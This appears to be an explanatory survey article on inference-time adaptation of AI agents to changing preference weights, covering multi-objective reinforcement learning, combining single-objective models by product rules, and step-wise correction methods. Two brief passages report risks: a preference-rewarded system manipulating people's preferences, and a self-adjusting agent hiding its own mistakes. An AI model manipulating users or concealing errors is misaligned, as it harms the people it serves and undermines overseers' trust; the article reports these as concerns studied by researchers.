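# Adapting an AI agent to changing human preferences at inference time, without retraining

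## What changes when preferences change, and why retraining is a poor response

Inference-time adaptation means changing how an AI agent balances competing aims while it is running, without retraining it. Training sets a model's internal numbers, and inference is the later stage when the finished model is used. *TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger wants speed when in a hurry and energy saving on a relaxed trip. The car and the roads are the same on both trips, but the passenger's priorities differ. A driving model trained for the hurried trip will serve the relaxed one badly, and training a new model every time the passenger's plans change is impractical.

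Language models have the same difficulty. A more helpful answer can be less concise, a very cautious answer can be of little use, and one person may want different things from the same model on different days.

### Three kinds of change

An *objective* is a single quality that designers score in an agent's behaviour, such as speed or harmlessness. *Weights* are numbers, normally non-negative and summing to one, that express how much each objective currently matters to a person. Most changes of preference are changes in these weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a commuter who usually balances time, cost, comfort and reliability in the same way, but balances them differently before an important meeting or when travelling with a companion.

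Sometimes a new objective appears. In another of their examples, an agent controls city traffic, and its designers have treated pollution as a single objective. A map of the results then shows high pollution around a school. No setting of the old weights can express a preference for less pollution there, because the old score combined pollution near the school with pollution everywhere else. The designers have to split the objective in two, one for overall pollution and one for pollution in sensitive places.

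An objective can also drop out. A passenger whose employer starts paying for the electricity may stop caring about energy use. If the system has a separate component for each objective, setting the weight on energy use to zero is enough. But Li and colleagues point out that when one agent has learned all its objectives jointly, adding or removing one typically means retraining the whole agent.

Two other things can be mistaken for a change in preference. One is a change in the world, such as ice on the road, after which a passenger may still want exactly what they wanted the day before. The other is a constant preference about the order of events. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives the example of a diner who wants dessert, but only after the main course. The paper also points out that an AI system's own actions may cause real changes in preference.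 Less diverse preferences can be easier to satisfy, so a system rewarded for satisfying people may have an incentive to manipulate them, and following their new preferences faithfully would not help the people it manipulated.

### The basic quantities

A *policy* is the rule, here a trained model, by which an agent chooses its next action or word. Each objective has its own reward function, and together these give every outcome a list of scores, the *reward vector*. Suppose the car has two driving styles. The fast style earns 9 points for speed and 2 for energy saving; the gentle style earns 3 and 8. The *weighted reward* is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight:

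R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂

A hurried passenger who gives speed a weight of 0.8 and energy a weight of 0.2 gets 7.6 from the fast style and 4.0 from the gentle one. If the weights are swapped for a relaxed trip, the same reward vectors give 3.4 for the fast style and 7.0 for the gentle one.

Using a weighted sum means assuming that people trade objectives against each other at a constant rate, which is sometimes false. An employee who is fined for each late arrival does not trade minutes against electricity this way, and Hayes and colleagues stress that no set of linear weights represents such a preference accurately. Most methods in this field use a weighted sum anyway.

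The *Pareto front* is the set of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Both driving styles are on it. A style that scored 2 and 7 would not be, since the gentle style beats it on both objectives.

Researchers often grade a set of trade-offs by its *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that the set beats, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, this is an area. If the reference point is zero points on both objectives, the fast style covers a rectangle of area 9 × 2 = 18 and the gentle style covers one of area 3 × 8 = 24. The rectangles overlap in an area of 3 × 2 = 6, so the hypervolume is 18 + 24 − 6 = 36.

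Hypervolume can rise when we add a style that no user with linear weights would choose. If we add a middling style that scores 5 on both objectives, neither of the other two styles beats it on both, so it belongs to the Pareto front and the hypervolume rises to 42. But it is worth 5 points under any weights, while the better of the other two is always worth at least 5.5. Hayes and colleagues object to hypervolume partly for this reason, and partly because a gain in hypervolume doesn't correspond to any amount of benefit a user could recognise. They recommend measuring the user's utility instead.

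The last two concepts concern training. Developers rarely train a model for an objective from nothing. They start from a *reference model*, which already drives or writes competently but favours no objective, and they charge a cost for moving away from it. This *KL penalty* uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's own choices, of the logarithm of how much likelier each choice has become than it was under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere. A number called beta (β) scales it, and training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

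expected weighted reward − β × KL divergence.

When the model is free to assign any probabilities it likes, this problem has an exact solution. If q is the probability that the reference model gives to a *trajectory* τ (a whole sequence of states and actions, or a whole written response), the best new probability p satisfies

p(τ) ∝ q(τ) · exp(R(τ) / β).

Training multiplies the old probability of each trajectory by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For the hurried passenger, the fast style's reward is 3.6 points higher than the gentle style's. If the reference model picks the two styles equally often, the optimal policy drives fast 97% of the time with β = 1, but only 71% with β = 4.

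### How ordinary preference training fixes one trade-off

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to score well on it, subject to the KL penalty. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the reference model.

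Preference training uses overall judgements. A rater who prefers a blunt, useful answer to a gentle, vague one has already traded helpfulness against tact, but the label records only which answer the rater preferred. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) states that DPO optimises one objective, and argues that training on an averaged preference "picks winners" among objectives that different people would weight differently. The trained model has no setting that lets a user reduce the weight on one of those objectives.

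Constitutional AI trains a model on an explicit list of written principles, but *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that changing the list still requires retraining the model. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists change over time as one of three core challenges for alignment, and static objectives as one of the weaknesses of both RLHF and DPO.

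Gans (2026) proves in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that a model trained for one set of preference weights can do strictly worse under another set than a system that waits to learn the weights and then picks the best response for them. The result holds when the model is trained with a KL penalty, the best response differs between the two sets of weights, and the penalty's coefficient β is small enough.

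In the car example, the policy trained for the hurried passenger with β = 1 gives the relaxed passenger about 3.5 points out of a possible 7.0. The untrained reference model, which chooses at random between the two styles, would have given 5.2. Raising β to 4 increases the relaxed passenger's score to 4.4 but lowers the hurried passenger's from 7.5 to 6.6.

The theorem's comparison favors selecting responses at inference, since it assumes a system that can find the best of all possible responses with no delay or expense. Gans accepts this, and says that building the preference into the model is the better choice when the objective is stable and searching among candidates at inference is slow or expensive.

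### Counting training runs

The most direct way to handle changing weights is to train a separate policy for each weighting. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), serving N weightings this way takes N training runs and N copies of the model, whereas training one model per objective takes only M runs for M objectives, and in practice N is much larger than M. With weights in steps of one tenth, two objectives allow 11 weightings, three allow 66, and five allow 1,001. Finer steps increase the number of weightings without limit, but the number of single-objective runs stays the same.

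Infinitely many weightings do not always need infinitely many policies. Hayes and colleagues note that a finite set can be enough. Without a KL penalty, two policies cover every passenger, because the fast style is best for every speed weight above one half and the gentle style for every weight below it. With the penalty, two policies are no longer enough. At β = 1, the optimal policy is to drive fast 97% of the time at a speed weight of 0.8 and 77% of the time at 0.6, and every weight in between has its own optimum.

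The optimal models for nearby weightings are still similar, so one could train models for a few weightings and use them to approximate the rest. Tsoi and Dönmez tried this with a version of DPO that produces a separate model for each weighting of two objectives. For a new weighting, they either used the nearest trained model or blended the two on either side. Both methods helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained directly for the new weighting.

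Not all objectives conflict, so the number of them also needs scrutiny. On HelpSteer, which people had scored, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in under 3% of pairs, and a single model improved both at every weight they tried. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed in 77% of pairs and gave a clean trade-off. This suggests that the rate of disagreement could show which objectives need their own weight. But on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had scored, the same test suggested that the objectives were compatible, yet every trained model got worse on the second one. Long, repetitive answers had distorted the scores, so it is hard to say whether the objectives really conflicted.

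Besides requiring training runs, M models take up memory, and some ways of combining them run all M for every word generated.

### Ways to avoid retraining

*Composition* keeps the single-objective models and combines them at inference according to the weights. One method averages the models' parameters, which requires that they share an architecture and a starting point. Another mixes their predictions for the next word, which requires a shared vocabulary. Li and colleagues do something similar with models that plan movements. Composition has an obvious way to handle each of the three kinds of change: altering the weights, training one more model, or setting a weight to zero. Its weakness is that the compromises it produces come from a combination rule, which may be wrong, rather than from training.

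A *weight-conditioned model* is a single model trained on many weightings, with the desired weights as part of its input. Lee and colleagues write the weights into the prompt, for instance "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reward each response in those proportions during training. The model is thus trained directly on compromises between objectives, and how well it learns them depends on which weightings are used in training. In their experiments, training mostly on balanced weightings worked for harmlessness against helpfulness, but for humour against helpfulness it collapsed the range of trade-offs the model could reach. They therefore keep shifting the training towards the weightings on which the current model performs worst. Adding a new objective requires further training, because the model has not been trained with a weight for it.

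*Instructions in the prompt* need no special training. The user can tell an ordinary model to be brief or to put safety first, and can name an objective that no developer foresaw. This can look identical to the method of Lee and colleagues from the outside, but nobody has trained the ordinary model to connect "80%" with a particular trade-off, so it may follow one request and neglect another. Storing preferences can at least save the user from repeating the request. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent with a memory for each user. The agent asks a question before acting if the request is ambiguous, looks up the stored preferences, and revises them after feedback. In the paper's tests, it adapted to changed preferences faster than versions without memory or with only one of the two channels of feedback.

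### From a set of policies to an agent that adjusts itself

The idea predates current language models and comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from a reward vector instead of a single number. In their guide, Hayes and colleagues criticise the usual engineering routine, in which a designer combines all the objectives into one reward, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour, adjusts the penalties and trains again. One of their objections is that when people change their minds, a single-objective agent needs retraining or updating.

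Their alternative is to learn a set of policies in advance, covering the preferences that might arise, and to switch between them without taking the agent out of service. Adapting a single policy after each change would also work eventually, but the user would have to put up with poor behaviour while the agent adapted. They discuss users whose preferences are unknown at training time and users whose preferences change later. In a further scenario, called "review and adjust", the user inspects the chosen policy before it runs and picks another if their wishes have changed. The review may also reveal a missing objective, as it did with the school.

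*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) has the agent review its own choice of policy. The agent starts with a default policy or, for a returning user, the one that suited them last time. After acting, it observes the person's reaction, such as a facial expression or a sound, and estimates whether and how the policy failed to match their preferences. It then selects a different policy from the set, either by ranking all of them against the revised preferences or by moving a short step along the Pareto front. The short step feels steadier to the user but adapts slowly when the change is large. The paper describes the update as "strictly not a learning process" because the underlying policies stay fixed.

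This framework is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and Harland and colleagues state two assumptions behind it. The agent must be able to read a frown correctly and trace it to the right objective, and the set of policies must contain one that suits the person better. They add that a system that supervises itself this way could hide its own mistakes, and suggest that it should explain its adjustments to the user. Even when everything works, the agent corrects itself only after treating the person wrongly, and the correction fits the circumstances of the previous interaction rather than the next one.

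## Training one model per objective so that the models can be combined

The exact rule for combining single-objective models trained with a KL penalty is to multiply their probabilities, each raised to the power of its objective's weight, and rescale the results to sum to one. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule for language models as one case of a more general theorem.

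### Deriving the product rule

For a single objective i with reward function Rᵢ, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

pᵢ(τ) = q(τ) · exp(Rᵢ(τ) / β) / Zᵢ,

where q is again the reference model and Zᵢ does the rescaling. Solving this equation for the reward gives

Rᵢ(τ) = β · log(pᵢ(τ) / q(τ)) + β · log Zᵢ.

Substituting this into the training objective shows why no other model does better. For any candidate model p, the expected reward minus the KL penalty comes to

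β · log Zᵢ − β · KL(p ‖ pᵢ).

The first term is the same for every candidate. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals pᵢ. So pᵢ is the single best model, and every other model falls short of it by β times its divergence from pᵢ.

The equation for the reward also shows why these models can be combined. If a single-objective model is perfectly trained, the ratio of the probabilities that it and the reference model assign to a response determines that response's reward, up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change which model is best.

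With two objectives, the best model for the weighted reward w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ is q multiplied by the exponential of that reward divided by β. Replacing each reward with its log-ratio gives

p(τ) ∝ q(τ) · (p₁(τ) / q(τ))^w₁ · (p₂(τ) / q(τ))^w₂.

If the weights sum to one, the powers of q cancel:

p(τ) ∝ p₁(τ)^w₁ · p₂(τ)^w₂.

The same steps work for any number of objectives. Neither p₁ nor p₂ depends on the weights, so developers can train both before anyone chooses a trade-off, and they don't need the reward functions after training. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for diffusion planners, where the product becomes a weighted sum of scores.

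### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt, A, B and C. A and C each do well on one objective and badly on the other, while B is a good compromise. With β = 1 and equal weights, the probabilities are as follows.

| Response | Reference model | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
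| B | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

For response B, the product rule gives the square root of 0.40 × 0.26, which is about 0.32. The other two responses come to 0.33 and 0.13. Dividing each number by their sum, 0.78, gives the product column.

Training directly on the weighted reward gives the same probabilities. The weighted rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these rewards gives 1.36, 1.34 and 0.54, which rescale to 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17. If the person changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, combining the same two models gives 0.24, 0.44 and 0.32.

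Plain averaging is a natural alternative that needs no rescaling. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the standard names for the two methods, calling averaging a linear opinion pool and the normalised weighted product a logarithmic one. They give different results when the models disagree. Model 1 gives response C a high probability and model 2 gives it one close to zero, but the average is still 0.24. The product lowers it to 0.17, and most of the probability removed from C goes to the compromise response.

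On the training objective, the product scores 1.178, the plain average 1.154 and the unmodified reference model 1.150, so averaging achieves only about 15% of the available improvement.

The product also stays much closer to the reference model than either component. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for model 1 and 0.14 for model 2. The two models pull A and C in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel out.

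### When the weights do not sum to one

The reference model drops out only when the weights sum to one. In general, as Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, write it, the rule is

p(τ) ∝ q(τ)^(1 − w₁ − w₂ − …) · p₁(τ)^w₁ · p₂(τ)^w₂ · …

To apply both objectives at full strength, give each a weight of one. The exponent on q is then −1, so we multiply the two models' probabilities and divide by the reference model's. In the example this gives 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. Leaving out the division gives 0.47, 0.46 and 0.07, because both models' probabilities already include the reference model's as a factor, and the product counts that factor twice.

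The sum of the weights therefore controls how far the result moves from the reference model, and their proportions control the trade-off between objectives. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) applies this scaling to a single trained model. Raising that model's probabilities to the power λ and the reference model's to the power 1 − λ gives the model that training with a penalty of β/λ would have produced. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models and reports the most stable results for λ between zero and one, where the output lies between the reference model and the trained one. Above one, the formula extrapolates beyond the trained model.

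Some weights can also be negative. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use positive weights that sum to more than one, and add a "negative" policy trained to favour responses that fail on any objective. This policy's negative weight brings the total back to one, so the reference model cancels as before. Their derivation assumes a fixed reference model, but in practice they train in rounds, and the combined policy from each round becomes the reference for the next.

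### What the training runs must have in common

The cancellation requires every single-objective model to start from the same reference model. If model 1 starts from q₁ and model 2 from q₂, their product is still the best model for the weighted reward, but measured against a blend of the two references, q₁^w₁ · q₂^w₂. Changing the weights then also changes the blend, so a user who asks for more brevity might also get the tone or errors of the model that the brevity training started from.

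The models also need the same β. A model trained under a weaker penalty changes more for the same reward, so its objective gets a weight of wᵢ/βᵢ in the product instead of wᵢ. If model 2 in the example had used β = 2, equal weights would give the first objective twice the weight of the second and produce 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24. Developers who know both values can correct for this. In the example, they would raise model 2 to the power 1 instead of 0.5, leave model 1 at 0.5, and use the general formula with q to the power −0.5.

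The scale of each reward also matters, because multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. If the scales differ, the mathematics is still exact, but a "50/50" setting doesn't give the rewards the equal influence a user expects. Hamidieh and colleagues computed 20 rewards from text statistics such as readability and formality, and standardised each using its mean and spread over 36,000 responses. This makes the numbers comparable, though a typical variation in harmlessness may still matter much more to a person than a typical variation in humour.

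Liang and colleagues give mismatched reward scales as a reason to mix models instead of rewards. But under the exact rule, mixing models doesn't remove the mismatch. A reward ten times larger produces a log-ratio ten times larger, and that difference carries over into the product of the models. Liang and colleagues avoid much of the problem in training by normalising each reward first.

That normalisation comes from *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) worked out the response probabilities at which this training settles, ignoring the algorithm's limit on the size of each update. They found that GRPO multiplies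 the reference probability by 1/(1 − x), whereas ordinary RLHF multiplies it by exp(x). Here x is the response's normalised advantage over the model's average response, divided by β.

Two developers who train with GRPO can set the same β and still break the condition that the product rule needs, for two reasons. Near the end of training, GRPO's penalty acts like a divergence averaged over the reference model's choices instead of the new model's. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the effective β vary from prompt to prompt.

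Dividing by the standard deviation can also remove information that a compromise depends on. Vojnovic and Yun find that, when a question has two possible answers and the groups are large, the trained probabilities depend on which answer has the higher reward but not on how much higher it is. Suppose one objective slightly favours the first answer, the other strongly favours the second, and the reference model is neutral. With equal weights, the product of the two trained models gives both answers the same probability, although the weighted reward favours the second. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty and dropping the division restores the RLHF form and therefore the product rule.

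### Why the penalty is necessary

Developers usually add a KL penalty to stop a model from producing strange text that happens to score well. Shi and colleagues show that combining models requires a penalty for a separate reason. Their simplest counterexample uses no penalty, two equally weighted objectives, and four possible responses.

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
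| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the best model for the first objective always gives response 1, and the best model for the second always gives response 2. The best compromise is response 3. Swapping the rewards of responses 3 and 4 makes response 4 the best compromise but leaves both single-objective models unchanged. A combination method that receives only the models and the weights cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must fail in at least one.

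With a KL penalty, β = 1 and a reference model that picks all four responses equally often, each single-objective model gives response 3 a probability of 0.29 and response 4 a probability of 0.17. In their product, response 3 is the most likely at 0.35, and the other three responses each have a probability of 0.22.

The general theorem concerns what Shi and colleagues call a *barrier* penalty, whose slope becomes infinite as a response's probability approaches zero. Such a penalty keeps every response's probability above zero, so the probability still reflects the reward. The KL penalty has this property. Total variation and chi-squared, two other measures of difference between models, lack it. They let a bad enough response drop to zero probability, after which the model no longer shows how bad the response was. Shi and colleagues construct a case with arbitrarily large loss for any penalty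 without a barrier and any method that uses only the trained models, the reference model and the weights.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but some pairs of models trained without a penalty may still combine well. The result also doesn't apply to methods that can still consult the reward functions. Besides KL, other smooth and strongly convex barrier penalties have their own exact combination rules. If the arguments of the KL divergence are swapped, for example, the rule averages the reciprocals of the probabilities and adds a normalising constant.

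A very weak penalty satisfies the theorem but can still cause problems. With β = 0.1 in the four-response example, the exact product gives response 3, the compromise, a probability of about 98%. But model 1 gives response 3 a probability of only 0.7% and response 4 about 0.005%, or one sample in 22,000. Choosing the compromise depends on the ratio between these two probabilities, which training has little opportunity to get right.

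### When the single-objective models are imperfect

In practice, training stops before the exact optimum. But Hamidieh and colleagues point out that any trained model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely β times its log-ratio to the reference. The product is therefore always the best model for the weighted sum of these *implicit rewards*, and it departs from the intended result to the extent that the implicit rewards differ from the intended ones.

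Shi and colleagues put a limit on the resulting loss. They assume that each trained model's log-probability for every response is within L of the ideal model's, and that the reference model's KL divergence from each trained and each ideal model is at most C. The loss is then at most

2 · exp(C) · L.

The loss is in units of reward divided by β, so it equals the KL divergence of the combined model from the ideal one. The exponential factor comes from the rescaling step. When the single-objective models are far from the reference, their product can be small everywhere, and dividing by a small total can magnify errors. The factor is only 1.4 in the three-response example, where C is 0.35, but it rises to 148 at C = 5.

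Shi and colleagues expect C to be small, because penalties and early stopping keep models near the reference. A more recent bound from Hamidieh and colleagues does not need C. It depends on the distance between the combined implicit reward and the intended reward, which is at most β · L under the first assumption of Shi and colleagues. The loss is then at most 2L, and also at most L²/2, however far the models have moved from the reference. For L = 0.1 in the three-response example, the older bound is 0.28, ten times the total improvement available there, and the newer one is 0.005.

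L is harder to keep small because it covers whole responses, including ones the model would almost never write. An error of 0.01 per word, always in the same direction, adds up to 3 over 300 words, which makes the newer bound 4.5. The typical loss should be much lower. Hamidieh and colleagues show that, for small errors, the loss is about half the variance of the error in the implicit reward, divided by β². They calculate this variance over the responses that the combined model produces, so an error on a response it never gives adds almost nothing to the loss. The approximation can fail badly if the combined model occasionally produces a response with a very large error, such as one that exploits a flaw in the reward.

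Both bounds apply to the product over complete responses. A language model that applies the rule one word at a time introduces a further error.

### Comparing the rule with actual training

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the prediction directly by training small language models on one reward each, combining them, and comparing each combination with a model trained on the corresponding weighted reward. The combined models wrote word by word, so the results also include the error this introduces.

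In one test, the two objectives were correct answers to mathematics problems and response length. For three weightings, the combined model's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens (words or pieces of words). The best single-objective model differed from the directly trained model by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

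How well the combinations worked depended on the training algorithm. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, preserves reward scales when the penalty is part of the reward. Combinations of PPO models typically achieved between 78% and 108% of the reward gain from direct training. GRPO and DPO discard the scale, so a model trained on a mixture of rewards moves about as far from the reference as a model trained on a single reward. The product of single-reward models moves less because its components partly cancel. Hamidieh and colleagues compensated by multiplying the combined log-ratio by a factor that they could calculate without further training. For unrelated models of equal strength and equal weights, this factor is about 1.4 for two models and 4 for sixteen. With this correction, the combinations typically achieved 83% to 100% of the gain.

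Models that earn similar rewards can still behave differently, so Hamidieh and colleagues also used KL divergence to check whether each combined model was closer to the directly trained model than the reference model was. The combined model was closer for all 32 reward mixtures with GRPO and all 11 with PPO, but for only 13 of 32 with DPO. They suggest this may be because DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, whereas GRPO and PPO train on responses that the model generates as it learns.

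## Why combining at each step can miss the best compromise

The product rule is exact for whole trajectories, but agents usually choose one step at a time because even a ten-minute car trip has too many possible trajectories for any computer to list. At each step, the agent multiplies the models' probabilities for the next action only, rescales the products to sum to one, and acts. This rescaling discards information about how badly the models will disagree later, so the agent can miss the best compromise.

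### Two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind door X, it chooses again between an outcome worth 1 point on the first objective and 0 on the second, written (1, 0), and the reverse, (0, 1). Door Y leads straight to (0.6, 0.6). The reference model picks each of the three trajectories equally often, β is 0.1, and the user weights the objectives equally. The weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so door Y is the best choice.

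| Trajectory | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product over whole trajectories | Product at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then (1, 0) | 98.2% | 0.004% | 21% | 49% |
| X, then (0, 1) | 0.004% | 98.2% | 21% | 49% |
| Y | 1.8% | 1.8% | 58% | 2% |

Each single-objective model goes through door X 98% of the time, because a model acting alone can then pick its own best outcome. The two models agree at the doors, so their product also chooses X 98% of the time. They conflict only behind the door, where they favour opposite outcomes and the combined agent effectively picks one at random.

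Behind door X, the products of the two models' probabilities add up to only 0.013, which shows that the models have almost nothing in common there. This sum is the only information the agent loses when it rescales the products to add up to 1. If the agent multiplied its probability for door X by 0.013 before choosing a door, it would pick Y 58% of the time, as the exact rule does.

The error mostly affects users who want a balance. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the best outcome is (1, 0), and the step-by-step agent reaches it 98% of the time. A stronger penalty also narrows the gap between the two rules. With β = 1 and equal weights, the exact rule picks Y 36% of the time and the step-by-step rule 33%, but at that penalty even the exact rule hardly improves on the reference model.

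### How large the error can be

Robotics researchers usually describe this problem with Q-functions. A *Q-function* gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A discount factor γ, between zero and one, shrinks rewards by a constant proportion for each step of delay. A *soft* Q-function also counts a bonus for randomness in the agent's later choices. The bonus is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, multiplied by a temperature α. It has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a reference model that chooses uniformly, with α in place of β. The best policy is then

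π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α).

Because of the exponential, averaging two soft Q-functions with weights gives the same policy as multiplying the two models' action probabilities. In the two-door example, with no discounting, both models give door X a soft Q-value of 1.00 and door Y one of 0.60, so the averages are also 1.00 and 0.60. But the correct value of X for the equally weighted objectives is only 0.57, with 0.50 from reward and 0.07 from the entropy bonus. The average is too high because it counts 1 point from the best outcome under each model's objective, although the agent can reach only one of those outcomes.

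Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, proved that the average of two soft Q-functions is never too low, and put a limit on how far it can be too high. For equal weights and α = 1, the limit C satisfies

C(s, a) = γ · E[ D(s′) + max C(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and E averages over the states that might follow. D is the *Rényi divergence* of order ½ between the two policies. Like the KL divergence, it is zero when the policies agree exactly. It is infinite when they have no action in common.

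The limit therefore grows with both disagreement and horizon. If the divergence were D at every step, the average could be too high by up to 9D with γ = 0.9 and 99D with γ = 0.99. Haarnoja and colleagues also bound the value lost by acting on the averaged Q-function. That bound adds up C along the agent's route, so it grows with the square of the horizon, to 81D and 9,801D for the same values of γ. They describe it as "likely quite loose". Later conflict doesn't change the agent's choice if every available action leads to the same amount of it, because all the Q-values are then too high by the same amount.

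The divergence between two deterministic policies is infinite unless they are identical. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that deterministic policies are poorly suited to composition, and that policies trained to keep some randomness should combine better.

The paper's robot tests used largely compatible objectives. In simulation, one policy was trained to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and another to push it to a given vertical position, with each leaving the other coordinate free. The combined policies ended 0.09 to 0.15 units from the target on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on both coordinates. A test on a real robot arm combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle. Over ten trials each, the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks, the stacking policy succeeded three times but hit the obstacle every time,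 and the combined policy succeeded every time without a collision.

These combinations needed no new experience, but the researchers did have to train a network to draw actions from the averaged Q-function, because a robot's joints can move in infinitely many ways. This training took far less time than learning the task from scratch.

### The exact correction

Haarnoja and colleagues left open whether a correction could remove the error. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, derived one. For weights b and 1 − b, the correct soft Q-function is

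Q(s, a) = b · Q₁(s, a) + (1 − b) · Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a),

where the correction C, which is now exact rather than a limit, satisfies

C(s, a) = −αγ · E[ log Σ π₁(a′ | s′)^b · π₂(a′ | s′)^(1−b) · exp(−C(s′, a′) / α) ].

The sum runs over the next actions a′. Without the last factor, the sum would equal the total that step-by-step rescaling discards, and its negative logarithm would be 1 − b times the Rényi divergence of order b between the policies. The last factor accounts for the policies' disagreement after each action. Hunt and colleagues describe the result as a discounted sum of divergences, weighted by the unscaled product of the two policies.

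There are no further decisions behind door X, so the last factor is 1 and the sum is 0.013. The correction is −0.1 × log 0.013, or about 0.43, which lowers the value of X from 1.00 to 0.57. Door Y leads to no disagreement and needs no correction. The agent now picks Y 58% of the time.

The calculation was easy because the example has only one later decision. In general, the correction at each step depends on the correction at the next, through to the end of the task. Neither single-objective model contains this information, because each learned only about the future under its own policy. Hunt and colleagues therefore trained a separate neural network to estimate C, using the experience already collected while training the two policies. The network takes b as an input and is trained on random values of it, so a user can change the weights later without retraining.

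Learning the correction reintroduces some of the training that composition was meant to avoid. Hunt and colleagues learn a separate correction for each pair of policies, and they expect corrections to become much harder to estimate when more than two objectives are combined. One practical advantage over training a weight-conditioned model is that developers never need to observe all the rewards together, because the correction depends only on the policies and on how the world responds to actions.

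In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) extended the correction to a KL penalty towards any reference policy. Their theorem also covers combinations other than weighted sums, such as taking the smaller of the two rewards at each step. They show that the correction is the optimal value function of another reinforcement learning problem. For a weighted sum, the rewards in that problem penalise disagreement between the policies.

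Solving this second problem can still be quicker than learning the combined task from scratch. In a small maze where the agent could earn its reward at either of two walls, Adamczyk and colleagues found that the correction converged much faster than the combined task's Q-function. The maze was simple enough to solve with exact calculations, so the result is weak evidence of how easily a neural network would learn the correction in a complicated environment.

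### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

Another approach is to record what each policy would earn on every objective, including the ones it wasn't trained for. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call these records *successor features*. For a policy π, they are

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ],

where φ₀ is the reward vector the agent receives for taking action a in state s, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the reward vectors it receives afterwards by following π. The result is a list with one expected total per objective. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding them up gives the policy's Q-value under any weights, with no further training.

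*Generalised policy improvement* uses these values to choose actions. In each state, the agent calculates the value of every action under every policy in its collection, using the current weights, and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax over a of ( max over i of w · ψᵢ(s, a) ).

In the two-door example, suppose one policy always ends at (1, 0) and another always ends at (0, 1). With equal weights, door X is worth 0.5 under either policy and door Y is worth 0.6, so the agent chooses Y. It avoids the earlier mistake because it computes each value from a single policy's future, instead of adding together the best parts of two incompatible futures.

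Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting agent does at least as well as every policy in the collection, from every state. It can do better than all of them because it can follow different policies in different states. If each estimated Q-value is within ε of the truth, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ = 0.99.

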